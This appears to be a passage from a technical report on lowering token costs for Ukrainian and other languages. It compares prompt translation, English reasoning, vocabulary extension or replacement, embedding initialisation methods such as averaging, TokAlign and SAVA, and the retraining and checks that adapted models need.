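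Lukauskas also compressed the translated passages with LLMLingua-2, which cut token use to less than a fifth of the original. The paper presents this favourably because it matched or beat compressing the original-language passages in three of the five languages. But accuracy was only 68 to 78%, and the model scored 63 to 67% in these languages on the full set of questions with no passage.

Saving input tokens doesn't always reduce the bill. In Çolak's test, a small model on the user's computer translated each programming task into English and shortened it. The table shows the results on three commercial models.

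| Model | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Bill | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −35% | −9% | −12.4% | 95.0 → 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | −34% | +3.5% | −0.4% | 98.3 → 99.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −47% | +42% | +15.1% | 99.5 → 99.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote longer answers to the rewritten prompts, and output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens. Accuracy held up, but the 200 tasks are variations on only 20 programming problems, most of them easy for these models. The answers were code and did not need translating back, whereas a service that answers customers in Ukrainian would also have to pay for that translation and accept its errors.

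A less drastic option is to let the model reason in English and answer in the user's language. Many reasoning models already do this at least some of the time. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) found that, on three Japanese benchmarks, only 33 to 43% of Qwen 3 8B's reasoning traces contained any Japanese. Jinnai then trained a related model to reason only in Japanese. It at best matched models that reasoned in English, and it did worse on the Japanese versions of a science test and a mathematics test. Asking a model to think in Ukrainian is therefore unlikely to improve its answers.

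Reasoning in English is not always shorter, though. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), a version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained to reason in the language of the question reached the same answers with less text than a version that reasoned in English. Models also often mix languages while reasoning, according to *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), so a team that asks for English reasoning should check which languages the model reasons in and how many tokens it uses.

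Somide advises translating only when no model is good enough in the original language. For Ukrainian, the token savings above are too small and uncertain to justify departing from that advice. They could justify it for Amharic on a model that splits the language into many tokens, although a model with a better tokeniser gives much the same saving without translation errors. Before relying on translation, a team should run the same few hundred requests both ways and compare the total cost, including translation. It should also have a speaker of the language check names, numbers and negations, because mistranslating them can produce a fluent answer to the wrong question.

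## Giving a trained model a new vocabulary

A team that has a model's weights can change the model's tokeniser. It has to decide how much of the vocabulary to change, which tokens to add, and what initial values to give each new token in the embedding table and output layer. These steps usually take much less computing power than the continued pretraining (further training on plain text) that normally follows.

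### How much of the vocabulary to change

The smallest change is to add characters that the vocabulary lacks. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, a single token for each character that it could previously write only as several tokens. They did this for 12 languages, including Amharic, Tamil and Shan, without training the model. Modern tokenisers lack longer Cyrillic tokens but, as Dobrovolskyi points out, already have every Cyrillic letter, so this method does nothing for Ukrainian.

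Vocabulary extension adds thousands of longer tokens and keeps all the old ones. English text still splits almost exactly as before, but the model grows. Llama 3.2 1B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so 32,000 new tokens add about 66 million numbers, or roughly 5% of the model.

A team can avoid this growth by replacing tokens it does not need. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) deleted the tokens in Llama 3's 128,000-token vocabulary that were rarest in an equal mix of Estonian and English text, and put Estonian tokens in their places.

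| Places reused | Bytes per Estonian token | Fall in Estonian token count | Bytes per English token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.64 | – | 4.86 |
| 1,000 | 3.29 | 20% | 4.86 |
| 4,000 | 3.79 | 30% | 4.86 |
| 16,000 | 4.46 | 41% | 4.86 |
| 64,000 | 5.20 | 49% | 4.87 |
| 112,000 | 5.39 | 51% | 4.39 |

Replacing up to half the vocabulary with Estonian tokens did not increase English token counts, but most of the reduction in Estonian tokens came from the first 16,000 replacements. English was unaffected because the deleted tokens mostly served other languages, which would now need more tokens. A team that also needs Hindi should include Hindi text in the sample it uses to choose deletions. Didenko adapted models to Ukrainian without changing the vocabulary size and kept English token counts within 0.05% of the original.

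Replacing the whole vocabulary is the most extensive change. In *Optimizing LLMs for Italian*, Moroni, Puccetti and colleagues (2025) replaced the tokenisers of two English-centred models with that of Minerva, a family of models trained from scratch on Italian and English. This cut Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary from 128,256 tokens to 32,768 and made the model 10% smaller. Its Italian fertility on web text fell from 1.67 to 1.39 tokens per word, but its English fertility rose by 15%, from 1.15 to 1.32.

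Sharthak, Pahalwan and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Tokenizer Flexibility in Language Models through Heuristic Adaptation and Supertoken Learning*, recommend replacing the vocabulary rather than extending it once a team needs more than several hundred new tokens. Extension keeps the old merges, which may split text in the new language badly. The Estonian results suggest a much higher threshold, since reusing 16,000 places in the vocabulary cut the token count by 41% with no loss in English.

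Extension also keeps every trained row of the embedding table, while replacement keeps only the rows of tokens that appear in both vocabularies. A team should therefore count the shared tokens before choosing, one of the checks that Alqahtani and colleagues recommend. Minerva's vocabulary shares 20,358 of its 32,768 tokens with Llama 3.1's, but only about 6% of the tokens in Google's Gemma appear in the vocabulary of Pythia, an older, mostly English model.

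### Choosing the tokens

If a word becomes a single token, the number of tokens saved is

saving = occurrences × (tokens − 1)

Qwen 3 splits "україни" ("of Ukraine") into four tokens, and Dobrovolskyi counted 1,820 occurrences of the word in the BrUK corpus. Encoding it as one token would save 1,820 × 3 = 5,460 tokens. The table lists five of the words with the largest savings, ranked by this formula.

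| Word | Meaning | Tokens in Qwen 3 | Occurrences | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| україни | of Ukraine | 4 | 1,820 | 5,460 |
| якщо | if | 4 | 1,523 | 4,569 |
| вони | they | 3 | 2,105 | 4,210 |
| його | his, him | 2 | 3,487 | 3,487 |
| вона | she | 2 | 2,322 | 2,322 |

Dobrovolskyi's own list ranks words by the tokens they take up now, which puts "його" second. Adding "його" to the vocabulary saves less than adding "якщо", because "його" takes two tokens and can lose only one per occurrence.

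Dobrovolskyi estimates that single tokens for the top 100 words would cut Qwen 3's token count by at most 7.6%, and the top 500 by at most 18.1%. Even as upper limits, these figures look high. The ten words that would save the most would together save about 37,000 tokens, or 1% of the 3.8 million in the corpus. To reach 7.6%, the other 90 would have to save an average of about 2,800 each, which is more than "вона" would save.

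The first word, "україни", is in lower case, but Ukrainian always capitalises the country's name, so Dobrovolskyi's program must have converted the text to lower case before counting. If it also counted tokens in lower case, the count of four tokens applies to a spelling that hardly ever occurs, and a new token for "україни" would never match "України". A usable ranking has to count words as they appear in running text, with their capitals and the space in front.

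Ranking whole words also overlooks shared stems. "Україна", "України", "Україні" and "Україну" are case forms of one name, and a single token for "Україн" would shorten all four. BPE is a better way to choose the tokens because it counts pairs of neighbouring pieces whichever word they occur in.

### How new merges build on old ones

Adding a token to the vocabulary does not guarantee that the tokeniser will produce it. The tokeniser applies its merges in a fixed order, with the new ones last, so a new merge can only join pieces that the old merges have left. Purason and colleagues give the example of "information", which an existing tokeniser splits into "inform" and "ation". Adding the tokens "infor" and "mation" changes nothing, because the old merges have already formed "inform" and "ation". Only a merge of those two pieces reduces the number of tokens in the word.

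Turning "україни" from four tokens into one can therefore use up three vocabulary entries, although the intermediate tokens may help other words.

The usual way to extend a vocabulary is to train a separate tokeniser on the new language and append the tokens that the old vocabulary lacks. Many of the appended tokens have the same problem as "infor" and "mation". Purason and colleagues instead continue the original BPE training. They split a sample of the new language with the existing tokeniser, resume merging from the resulting pieces, and add the new merges to the end of the original merge list.

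The comparison between the usual method and continued training covered 70 languages, with 100 million characters of text for each. When 32,000 tokens were added to Qwen 2.5's vocabulary, merging could never produce 10.5% of the tokens from the usual method, but it could produce all of those from continued training. In 10,000 test documents, 20.9% of the tokens from the usual method never appeared, compared with 7.0% of those from continued training. Continued training also averaged 9.6% more text per token.

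The advantage was larger for the nine Cyrillic languages, averaging 11.2% on Qwen 2.5 and 5.1% on Llama 3 across extensions of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. It was smaller on Llama 3 partly because its tokeniser checks whether a whole chunk of text is in the vocabulary before applying any merges, so it can use some tokens that merging can't produce.

Tokens also have to be deleted in an order that doesn't break the remaining ones. In the toy corpus of 23 words, BPE built "also" from al and als. Neither appears in the final text, because every copy has become part of "also". A program that deleted the rarest tokens first would remove them and make "also" impossible to form. Purason and colleagues start with the rarest tokens but delete only those from which no other token is built, so als can be deleted only after "also". When they replaced 32,000 tokens of Llama 3's vocabulary, deleting by frequency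 alone left 2,309 tokens that could no longer be formed, and their method left none.

In scripts with attached vowel signs, the pre-tokeniser's cuts limit what new merges can do. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* reports that 1,000 new merges lowered Llama 3's Nepali premium from 2.58 to 2.32, and another 63,000 lowered it only to 2.20, close to the limit of 2.19 set by the cuts. Changing the rule so that vowel signs stay inside words did not help by itself, because the old merges still split the text in the same places. The new rule together with 32,000 merges lowered the premium to 1.01.

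The changed rule doesn't affect the token IDs of English text, but it changes how text is split in 61 of the 204 languages in FLORES-200. Restricting the rule to Devanagari avoids nearly all of these changes. One standard class in the Hugging Face library restores the old rule without warning when it loads the tokeniser, so a team should recount the tokens in a sample after loading.

Hugging Face also lets a team register whole strings as "added tokens", which the software matches before it applies the pre-tokeniser's rule. This brought Nepali to 1.025 times the English token count on Llama 3 without changing the rule. But the software takes the longest match anywhere in the text, and 21% of the matches began in the middle of a word.

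Ukrainian avoids this problem except in words with an apostrophe, but adding Ukrainian tokens affects other Cyrillic languages. In the Nepali experiments, every new token had to contain a complete Devanagari character, so none could occur in English text. The same filter for Cyrillic would protect English but not Russian or Bulgarian. Merges learned from Ukrainian apply wherever the same pieces are adjacent, so the model would receive some Russian words as new, barely trained tokens.

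### Starting values for the new tokens

Tokens that appear in both the old and new vocabularies keep their trained weights. Each token that appears only in the new vocabulary needs a new row in the embedding table and another in the output layer.

Filling these rows with random numbers works badly. The model's layers have learned to respond to particular patterns in the embeddings, and a random row for "також" ("also") carries no information about the word, so it adds noise to every sentence that contains it. In the output layer, a random row can also give the token a high score where it makes no sense.

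A better start is to average the rows of the pieces into which the old tokeniser splits the new token. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev (2024), in *Facilitating Large Language Model Russian Adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation*, write this as

v_new = (1/K) × (v_old,1 + v_old,2 + … + v_old,K)

where K is the number of pieces. Qwen 3 splits "також" into three pieces. Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers and that the rows of these pieces were (0.6, −0.3, 0.9), (0.0, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.0, −0.6). Their sum is (0.9, 0.3, 0.6), so the new row is (0.3, 0.1, 0.2). Fast Vocabulary Transfer (FVT), which Gee and colleagues published in 2022, is exactly this method. It copies the rows of shared tokens and averages pieces for the rest.

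Averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces loses their order. If a tokeniser splits both "кіт" ("cat") and "тік" ("tic") into single letters, the two words get the same embedding row. Heavy fragmentation makes this worse, because an average of single-letter embeddings carries little information about any particular word.

Sharthak and colleagues' method, TokenAdapt, refines the average by giving more weight to pieces that are long or close in meaning to the whole token, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. It then mixes this weighted average with the rows of the old tokens whose meaning is closest to the new one. Leaving out the less similar of these old tokens made the model's predictions worse.

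### Methods that use more than the token's own pieces

Several methods build a new token's row from the rows of tokens used in similar ways. FOCUS (Dobler and de Melo, 2023) splits text in the new language with the new tokeniser and trains a small set of word vectors on it, so that tokens from similar contexts get similar vectors. It then compares each new token with every token that the two vocabularies share and turns the similarities into weights, most of which are zero. The new row is the weighted sum of the shared tokens' rows. For example, the row of "також" ("also") might be 0.8 times the row of its synonym "теж" plus 0.2 times the row of "ще" ("still"). This works poorly if the vocabularies share few tokens. CLP-Transfer uses the same idea but takes the similarities from a small model that already uses the new tokeniser.

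WECHSEL, published by Minixhofer, Paischer and Rekabsaz in 2022, also draws on words in the old language, so "também" can get its row from "also". It needs ready-made word vectors for both languages and a bilingual dictionary to bring them into one space. It then splits words with each tokeniser to compute a vector for every token. Each new token's row is a weighted average of the rows of the old tokens closest to it.

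Moroni and colleagues introduced SAVA, which requires a helper model already trained with the new tokeniser. They used Minerva 3B. Every token shared by the two vocabularies has one embedding h in the helper model and another, v, in the model being adapted. SAVA finds the matrix W and vector b that make

Wh + b

as close as possible to v, measured by the squared error summed over all shared tokens. Applying the same W and b to the helper's embeddings of the new tokens gives their rows. The rows reflect how the helper model uses each token in the target language, but the method works only if somebody has already trained a suitable helper.

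*TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) gives each new token a copy of an old token's row in both the embedding table and the output layer. To match the tokens, it splits the same mixture of multilingual text, code and mathematics, about a billion tokens in all, with the old and new tokenisers. It then computes a vector for each token from how often it occurs near every other token, and matches each new token to the old token with the most similar vector.

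*TokAlign++* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) improves the matching by treating the two vocabularies as two languages and using a tool for finding word translations. Some tokens are similar to almost every other token and would attract too many matches, so the method lowers their similarity scores. It can also take the token vectors from the model's own last layer, so it doesn't need to process a corpus.

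The model can already use copied rows, but there may be too few for each new token to have its own. Pythia has about 50,300 tokens and Gemma has 256,000, so moving Pythia to Gemma's vocabulary means using each old row about five times on average. The model can't distinguish new tokens that share a row until further training separates them.

Zero-shot tokenizer transfer, or ZeTT (Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić, 2024), uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network. Once trained for a particular language model, the hypernetwork can produce embedding rows for the tokens of a new vocabulary. Li and colleagues report that training it for Pythia 2.8B took about 661 GPU hours, more than three times as long as the continued pretraining that followed. TokAlign's matching took under two hours on an ordinary server without GPUs.

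### The output layer

Small models often use the same table for input embeddings and output, as Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 0.6B do. If a model has separate tables, a team can apply the same method to each, but a starting row that works well for input may work badly for output.

The output layer scores each token by multiplying its row with the model's current internal state. If a new token's row is the average of its old pieces' rows, its score is the average of their scores. Suppose the model is about to write "також" and gives the three old pieces scores of 10, 2 and 0, because only the first can come next. The new token then scores 4. A token's probability grows exponentially with its score, so the new token is only e^(4−10), or 0.25%, as likely as the first old piece. After an extension, which keeps the old pieces, the model will go on writing the word in three tokens.

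This matches what Tikhomirov and Chernyshev describe. An adapted model keeps writing with the old tokens until it has had further training, so averaging alone can shorten the prompt, but answers still take as long as before.

Churchill and Skiena warn of a related problem, which they call vote-splitting. If the right continuation has a probability of 60%, divided equally between the old first piece and the new token, each gets 30%, and a wrong token with 40% ranks first. Their simplest remedy is to use the new tokens for input and the old ones for output, which keeps the saving only on input. Deleting the old pieces from the output layer would harm other languages that need them. Another option is to add the two probabilities and give the total to whichever of the two tokens was more likely. Churchill and Skiena proposed these remedies but did not test them.

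### Quality before any training

Churchill and Skiena measured how much their new character tokens changed Llama 3.2 1B's representation of a sentence. They averaged the model's last hidden state over each FLORES sentence, once with the old tokens and once with the new ones. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Plain averaging gave a mean similarity of 0.809 across the 12 languages. Scores ranged from 0.624 for Amharic to 0.982 for traditional Chinese, with Hindi at 0.868 and Tamil at 0.734. Using the rows of the two nearest old tokens gave a mean of 0.719. This method scored exactly the same as averaging in ten languages, presumably because the nearest tokens were the character's own two pieces, but it scored only 0.051 in Amharic and 0.246 in Shan.

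Churchill and Skiena caution that such scores mean little on their own, since a model that represents all sentences alike would score near 1 with any tokens. The test also covers only reading, so it misses the problems in the output layer.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Li and colleagues replaced the vocabulary of Pythia 1B with that of Alibaba's Qwen 2 and measured perplexity immediately afterwards, adjusting the figures to make them comparable with the original tokeniser's.

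| Starting rows | Ukrainian | English | Mean of 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia 1B, no swap | 6.7 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| TokAlign | 150 | 100 | 120 |
| Hypernetwork (ZeTT) | 250 | 130 | 340 |
| FOCUS | 1,600,000 | 1,800,000 | 310,000 |

The columns can't be compared because Pythia splits Ukrainian into smaller pieces than English. Within the Ukrainian column, TokAlign raised perplexity from 6.7 to 150, or from about 2.7 to 7.2 bits per token. That is the best result in the table, but the model is still unusable without further training.

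FOCUS gave an English perplexity of 1.8 million, which is worse than uniform guessing. Qwen 2 has about 152,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of around 150,000. The FOCUS model was confidently wrong, probably because its new output rows gave high scores to unsuitable tokens.

In the later test, Li, Deng and colleagues moved Pythia 1B to Gemma's vocabulary and measured perplexity in 15 languages. The mean rose from 7.0 before the swap to 78 with TokAlign++, about 140 with TokAlign and about 200 with the hypernetwork. In Ukrainian, perplexity was 160 with TokAlign and 320 with the hypernetwork.

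Neither of these studies tested averaging a token's own pieces. Their "Mean" baseline gives every new token the same row, the average of the entire old vocabulary, which is a much weaker method. Sharthak and colleagues made the direct comparison by swapping the tokenisers of Llama 3.2 3B and a Qwen 2.5 model of similar size. Their overall perplexity figures were at most about half those of plain averaging, on a mixture of English, Hindi, code and mathematics. Weighting the pieces and adding similar tokens therefore seems to help at the start.

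### Does a better start still matter after training?

The case for simple averaging rests mainly on results after enough training. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev chose it because Tejaswi and colleagues (2024) had found that it gave the best expected quality, though its differences from more specialised methods were too small to distinguish from noise. Li and colleagues report that Mundra and colleagues (2024) also found that simple averages performed about as well as some sophisticated methods.

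Moroni and colleagues tested this for Italian. They gave Mistral 7B the Minerva vocabulary with four kinds of starting rows, and trained each version on the same 12 billion tokens. The table gives each version's mean accuracy on six Italian multiple-choice tests, on which the original model scored 65.4%.

| Starting rows | After 200 batches (%) | After 2,000 batches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.0 | 65.6 |
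| Similar tokens (CLP-Transfer) | 61.2 | 67.0 |
| Average of pieces (FVT) | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| Linear map (SAVA) | 64.0 | 67.0 |

By the end of training, the three informed methods (averaging, CLP-Transfer and SAVA) were within 0.1 points of each other. Averaging was ahead of CLP-Transfer early on and matched SAVA throughout, although SAVA had the lowest loss at the start. Random rows closed most of the gap, but took 2,000 batches to reach about the level that averaging and SAVA reached after 400.

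On Llama 3.1 8B, SAVA scored 66.3% across six tests and averaging scored 65.8%. SAVA led only because of one test of yes-or-no questions, where it scored almost five points higher. Over the other five tests, averaging was 0.4 points ahead.

The TokAlign experiments gave the opposite result. Li and colleagues moved Pythia 2.8B to Gemma's vocabulary and trained every version for the same 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. Mean accuracy on six English tests was 35.5% with random rows, 48.1% with WECHSEL, 49.5% with FOCUS, 51.8% with the hypernetwork and 53.7% with TokAlign. The original model scored 55.0%. These differences are large after a similar amount of training, so more training does not automatically remove the effect of a poor start.

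Two differences between the experiments may explain the disagreement. First, half of Minerva's tokens were already in Mistral's vocabulary and kept their trained rows, while Pythia had rows for only about 6% of Gemma's tokens. The more new rows a method has to create, the more its quality matters. Second, the TokAlign study left out the simple method of averaging each token's pieces, so it shows only that TokAlign beats other elaborate methods. Testing FVT on the move from Pythia to Gemma would resolve much of the disagreement.

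Averaging is the sensible starting point for extending a model to Ukrainian, because all the old rows stay in place, most new tokens consist of a few existing pieces, and the calculation takes minutes. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* cautions that averaging may work less well for long new tokens than for short ones, so words like "відповідальність" ("responsibility"), which Qwen 3 splits into nine tokens, are worth checking separately.

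If the new vocabulary fully replaces the old one and shares few tokens with it, TokAlign is worth trying as well, since it takes only a few hours and no GPUs. The team should compare the two methods after a short training run on the same text. Perplexity measured immediately after the swap is less reliable, because SAVA's early lead over averaging on Mistral had disappeared by the end of training.

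## Retraining the adapted model and judging the result

Continued pretraining adjusts the new embedding and output rows from rough starting values to usable ones, and it needs far less text than the model's original training.

### Training in two stages

Training adjusts the model's numbers a little after each batch of text to reduce its error. At first, most of the error comes from the new rows. If every layer can change from the start, the inner layers, which worked well before the swap, begin adapting to rows that will soon change. Li and colleagues therefore trained only the embedding table and the output layer in the first half of TokAlign's training, and the whole model in the second half.

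This schedule let them use a high learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. When they trained all of Pythia 1B from the first step at the same rate, the loss jumped and the final model was worse. For TokAlign++, Li and colleagues varied the length of the first stage and got the best results when it took up 50 or 60% of training. On the 1B and 6.9B models, training everything from the start did worse than never training the inner layers.

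TokAlign ran the competing methods at a low learning rate to avoid such jumps, so part of its lead over methods like FOCUS may come from its training schedule rather than its starting rows.

Moroni and colleagues trained all of Mistral 7B in a single stage at a very low learning rate, and it regained its Italian accuracy after about 2 billion tokens. Half of its new vocabulary had kept trained rows, so training everything at once was less disruptive. Using two stages matters more when nearly every row is new. The learning rate needs testing in either case. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev tried four rates on a fifth of their Russian text before the full run and found that the results depended heavily on the choice.

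### How much text, and how much English

A few billion tokens of training usually bring back most of what the model could do before. After 2 billion tokens, TokAlign++ had restored 98.2% of Pythia's original accuracy with Gemma's vocabulary, and 96.5% of Llama 3 8B's. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev estimate that good Russian rows need at least 40 GB of text. That is about 5 billion tokens if nearly all the text is Cyrillic, at two bytes per letter and about 3.8 characters per token. When they replaced Mistral's whole vocabulary, accuracy was still rising near the end of their 96 GB of text.

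Some teams train for longer because they also want a better model. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how T-Tech, a Moscow company, replaced 34,000 rare non-Cyrillic tokens in Qwen 3 32B with Cyrillic ones and trained the model on 40 billion tokens. T-Tech used instructions with answers written by a larger Qwen model, instead of plain text. Models trained on mixtures that included some plain text did worse at reasoning, scoring 60% on a Russian version of a mathematics competition, compared with 67% without it.

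Training on one language can make a model forget skills in others, so teams mix in English. English made up 25% of the mix in the Italian study, 36% for T-pro and half in the Estonian experiment by Purason and colleagues. Even with half, Llama 3.2 3B's score on an English reading test fell from 74.2% to 65.0% after the Estonian training. A copy trained on the same text with the old tokeniser fell to 64.7%, so the training caused the loss, not the new vocabulary. On an English test of pronoun resolution, both versions lost less than a point. Teams therefore need several English tests, because one may miss the damage.

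### Learned Embedding Propagation

Most models that people talk to are instruction-tuned, meaning the developer trained them further on example requests and answers. A team normally adapts the base model, the version before this tuning, and then has to repeat the tuning itself. Developers seldom publish their tuning data. T-Tech built its own set of about 500,000 examples, while Tikhomirov and Chernyshev avoid most of that work with Learned Embedding Propagation (LEP). LEP needs both the base model and its tuned version, and has four steps.

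1. Give the base model a Russian vocabulary and fill each new row with the average of its old pieces.
2. Train only the embedding table and the output layer on Russian text, leaving the inner layers of the base model as they were.
3. Work out how tuning changed the original embedding table. If I_base is the base model's table and I_tuned the tuned model's, find the matrix D that brings I_base × D as close as possible to I_tuned.
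4. Multiply the trained Russian table by D and put the result into the tuned model. Do the same for the output layer with a matrix of its own.

The tuned model keeps its inner layers, and with them most of what it learned from the examples. This can work because the Russian training did not change the base model's inner layers, so the two models still correspond.

Tikhomirov and Chernyshev tried three versions of step 3. The first skips D and copies the Russian rows directly. The second fits D on the tokens that the old and new vocabularies share. The third converts both original tables to the Russian vocabulary by averaging, then fits D on all the tokens in that vocabulary. On OpenChat 3.5, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, the three versions scored 0.608, 0.607 and 0.609 with an extended vocabulary. Each score is an average, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 17 mostly Russian datasets that cover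 knowledge, comprehension, summarising and copying. The choice of vocabulary made a larger difference. Llama 3 8B scored 0.597 at best with an extended vocabulary and 0.570 with a completely new BPE one.

They then lightly tuned both the adapted and the original models on a public Russian instruction set, with 2,000 added tasks that require copying a long Wikipedia text exactly.

| Version | OpenChat 3.5 | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
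|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.607 | 0.610 |
| Original, light tuning | 0.615 | 0.616 |
| Extended vocabulary, LEP only | 0.609 | 0.597 |
| Extended vocabulary, LEP and light tuning | 0.632 | 0.618 |

The tuning accounts for nearly all of Llama's improvement. For OpenChat, 0.017 of the 0.025 gain remains after subtracting the effect of tuning, and this remainder could come from the Russian text or from the vocabulary. OpenChat's gain came from comprehension and copying, and its score on exam questions did not improve.

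The copying tasks teach the adapted model to reproduce text accurately. With a completely new unigram vocabulary, OpenChat copied only 65% of Russian paragraphs correctly after LEP. Training on ordinary instructions raised this to 75%, and adding the copying tasks raised it to 99.9%. A model that miscopies a paragraph is confusing its new tokens, and it may also get names and quotations wrong in normal use.

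### Completed adaptations

The largest vocabulary change for Ukrainian is in Lapa, a model that researchers from three Ukrainian universities and one Polish university built from Google's Gemma 3 12B. According to the model page, Lapa LLM's *lapa v0.1.3 instruct*, they replaced 80,000 of about 250,000 tokens, and the model needs about a third fewer tokens for Ukrainian. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) reports the same saving on the same base model, with a new tokeniser that raised the amount of Ukrainian text per token by 49%, from 2.98 to 4.44.

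The table below gives scores out of 100, first for the original model and then for the adapted one. Each project used its own tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Model and target | Tokens per word | Speed | Target-language score | English score | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Italian | 1.88 → 1.39 (−26%) | – | 65.4 → 67.0 | lower | 12B tokens, 25% English |
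| Llama 3.1 8B, Italian | 1.67 → 1.39 (−17%) | – | 66.4 → 66.3 | lower than with old tokeniser | 12B tokens, 25% English |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Estonian | −41% | training takes 26% less time | 44.1 → 48.7 | 74.2 → 65.0 | 5.3B tokens, half English |
| OpenChat 3.5, Russian | −35% | – | 60.7 → 63.2 | – | up to 96 GB |
| Llama 3 8B, Russian | −24% | – | 61.0 → 61.8 | – | up to 96 GB |
| Qwen 3 32B, Russian (T-pro 2.0) | 3.63 → 2.71 (−25%) | – | 58.2 → 66.0 | – | 40B tokens, 36% English |
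| Qwen 3 32B, Russian (RuadaptQwen3) | 3.63 → 3.26 (−10%) | – | 58.2 → 57.4 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B, Ukrainian | −33% | almost 1.5 times | – | – | – |

The Italian rows come from Moroni and colleagues, the Estonian reading comprehension row from Purason and colleagues, and the OpenChat and Llama 3 rows from Tikhomirov and Chernyshev. The Qwen rows come from *T-pro 2.0*, which averages token counts over eight Cyrillic-script languages, including Ukrainian. RuadaptQwen3, a rival model, is aimed at Russian, so the average probably understates its saving in that language. It solved 44% of a set of Russian olympiad problems, against 53% for the original Qwen 3. The comparison appears fair to both models on paper, but T-Tech ran it and chose the tests.

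One of Lapa's developers told the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua that the model generates text 1.5 times faster than Gemma 3, in line with the drop in its token count. The claim on the model page of three times fewer computations doesn't follow from the token count, because even if all the work grew with the square of the number of tokens, 1.5 times fewer tokens would reduce it only 2.25 times. T-pro's advertised speed-up of 1.85 times comes instead from a small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

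The best measurement of speed comes from eBay, where Herold, Kozielski and colleagues added 30,000 tokens for online-shop text to Llama 3.1 8B (*Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment*, 2025). When the new tokens shortened requests by 20%, one GPU handled 21% more requests of 300 words and 29% more of 3,000 words. The larger vocabulary made each step only 1% slower, and accuracy on shop tasks and general tests stayed the same.

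### Vocabulary or extra text?

Three of the projects also trained a control copy with the old tokeniser, which separates the effect of the new vocabulary from that of the extra text.

| Model and test | Original | More text, old vocabulary | More text, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, six Italian tests | 65.4 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, six Italian tests | 66.4 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
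| Llama 3.2 3B, Estonian reading | 44.1 | 52.9 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Estonian cause and effect | 55.4 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B, Russian (MERA) | – | 56.0 | 57.4 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the training text. The new vocabulary moved scores by about a point up or down, except on Estonian reading, where it lowered the score by four points and the margins of error barely overlap.

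The Italian comparison is less favourable to the new vocabulary than it looks, because the adapted copy of Mistral saw more Italian text and still scored slightly lower. Both copies trained on 12 billion tokens, but the adapted copy's Italian tokens held about 35% more words. The Estonian comparison used the same 24 billion characters of text for both tokenisers, which came to 7.2 billion tokens with the old one and 5.3 billion with the new one. The new vocabulary did better on written answers to Italian questions. The adapted Llama scored 69.1, close to the original's 69.2, while the copy with the old tokeniser fell to 66.7.

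T-pro 2.0 beat Qwen 3 by 7.8 points on MERA, a Russian benchmark, but in the test on the 8B model the vocabulary accounted for only 1.4 points. Most of the rest probably comes from the instruction data and the tuning.

No such control exists for Lapa. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares it with Gemma 3 12B under identical settings, so size and model family can't explain a difference in their scores. But Lapa has both a new vocabulary and new Ukrainian training, and separating their effects would require a copy of Gemma trained on Lapa's text with the old tokeniser.

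### Checks before the model goes into use

A team should compare loss per character or byte, as for any two models with different tokenisers. Li and colleagues rescale perplexity to the same effect:

perplexity = exp(total loss / tokens under the old tokeniser)

Both models' losses are then divided by the same number. By this measure, Pythia 1B's Ukrainian perplexity fell from 6.7 to 5.2 after it was switched to Qwen 2's vocabulary and trained further on multilingual text. Its English perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.6.

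The model must also write with its new tokens, not only read them. Herold and colleagues compared, word by word, the probability the model gave to the old and new tokenisations. The new one was more probable in about 98% of cases, and in 95% for texts under 15 words. An easier test is to ask the model for a copy of a Ukrainian text and count the tokens in its answer.

Some new tokens may never occur. Purason and colleagues turn each vocabulary entry back into text, tokenise that text, and count the entries that don't come back as a single token. The shortcut that looks up whole chunks in the vocabulary must be switched off for this test, or every entry passes. Didenko ran a similar audit on two Ukrainian tokenisers, after replacing 28,134 tokens in Nemotron-3 and 45,398 in GPT-OSS, and found no broken entries. A token can pass and still be missing from the training text, so its embedding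 row stays at its starting value. Counting how often each new token occurs in the tokenised training text finds these cases.

The adapted model needs a separate test on code because programming tokens can look rare enough to delete in a sample of Ukrainian and English prose. T-Tech kept every purely Latin token, all punctuation and every token of one or two characters. Its T-pro model then scored 56.3% on a Russian version of a programming test, compared with 53.7% for Qwen 3.

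Chat formatting can break without any drop in benchmark scores. Special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the software around the model relies on their IDs staying the same. A team can tokenise one formatted conversation with the original and adapted tokenisers, compare the markers' IDs, and then check that the model stops where it should in a few hundred answers.

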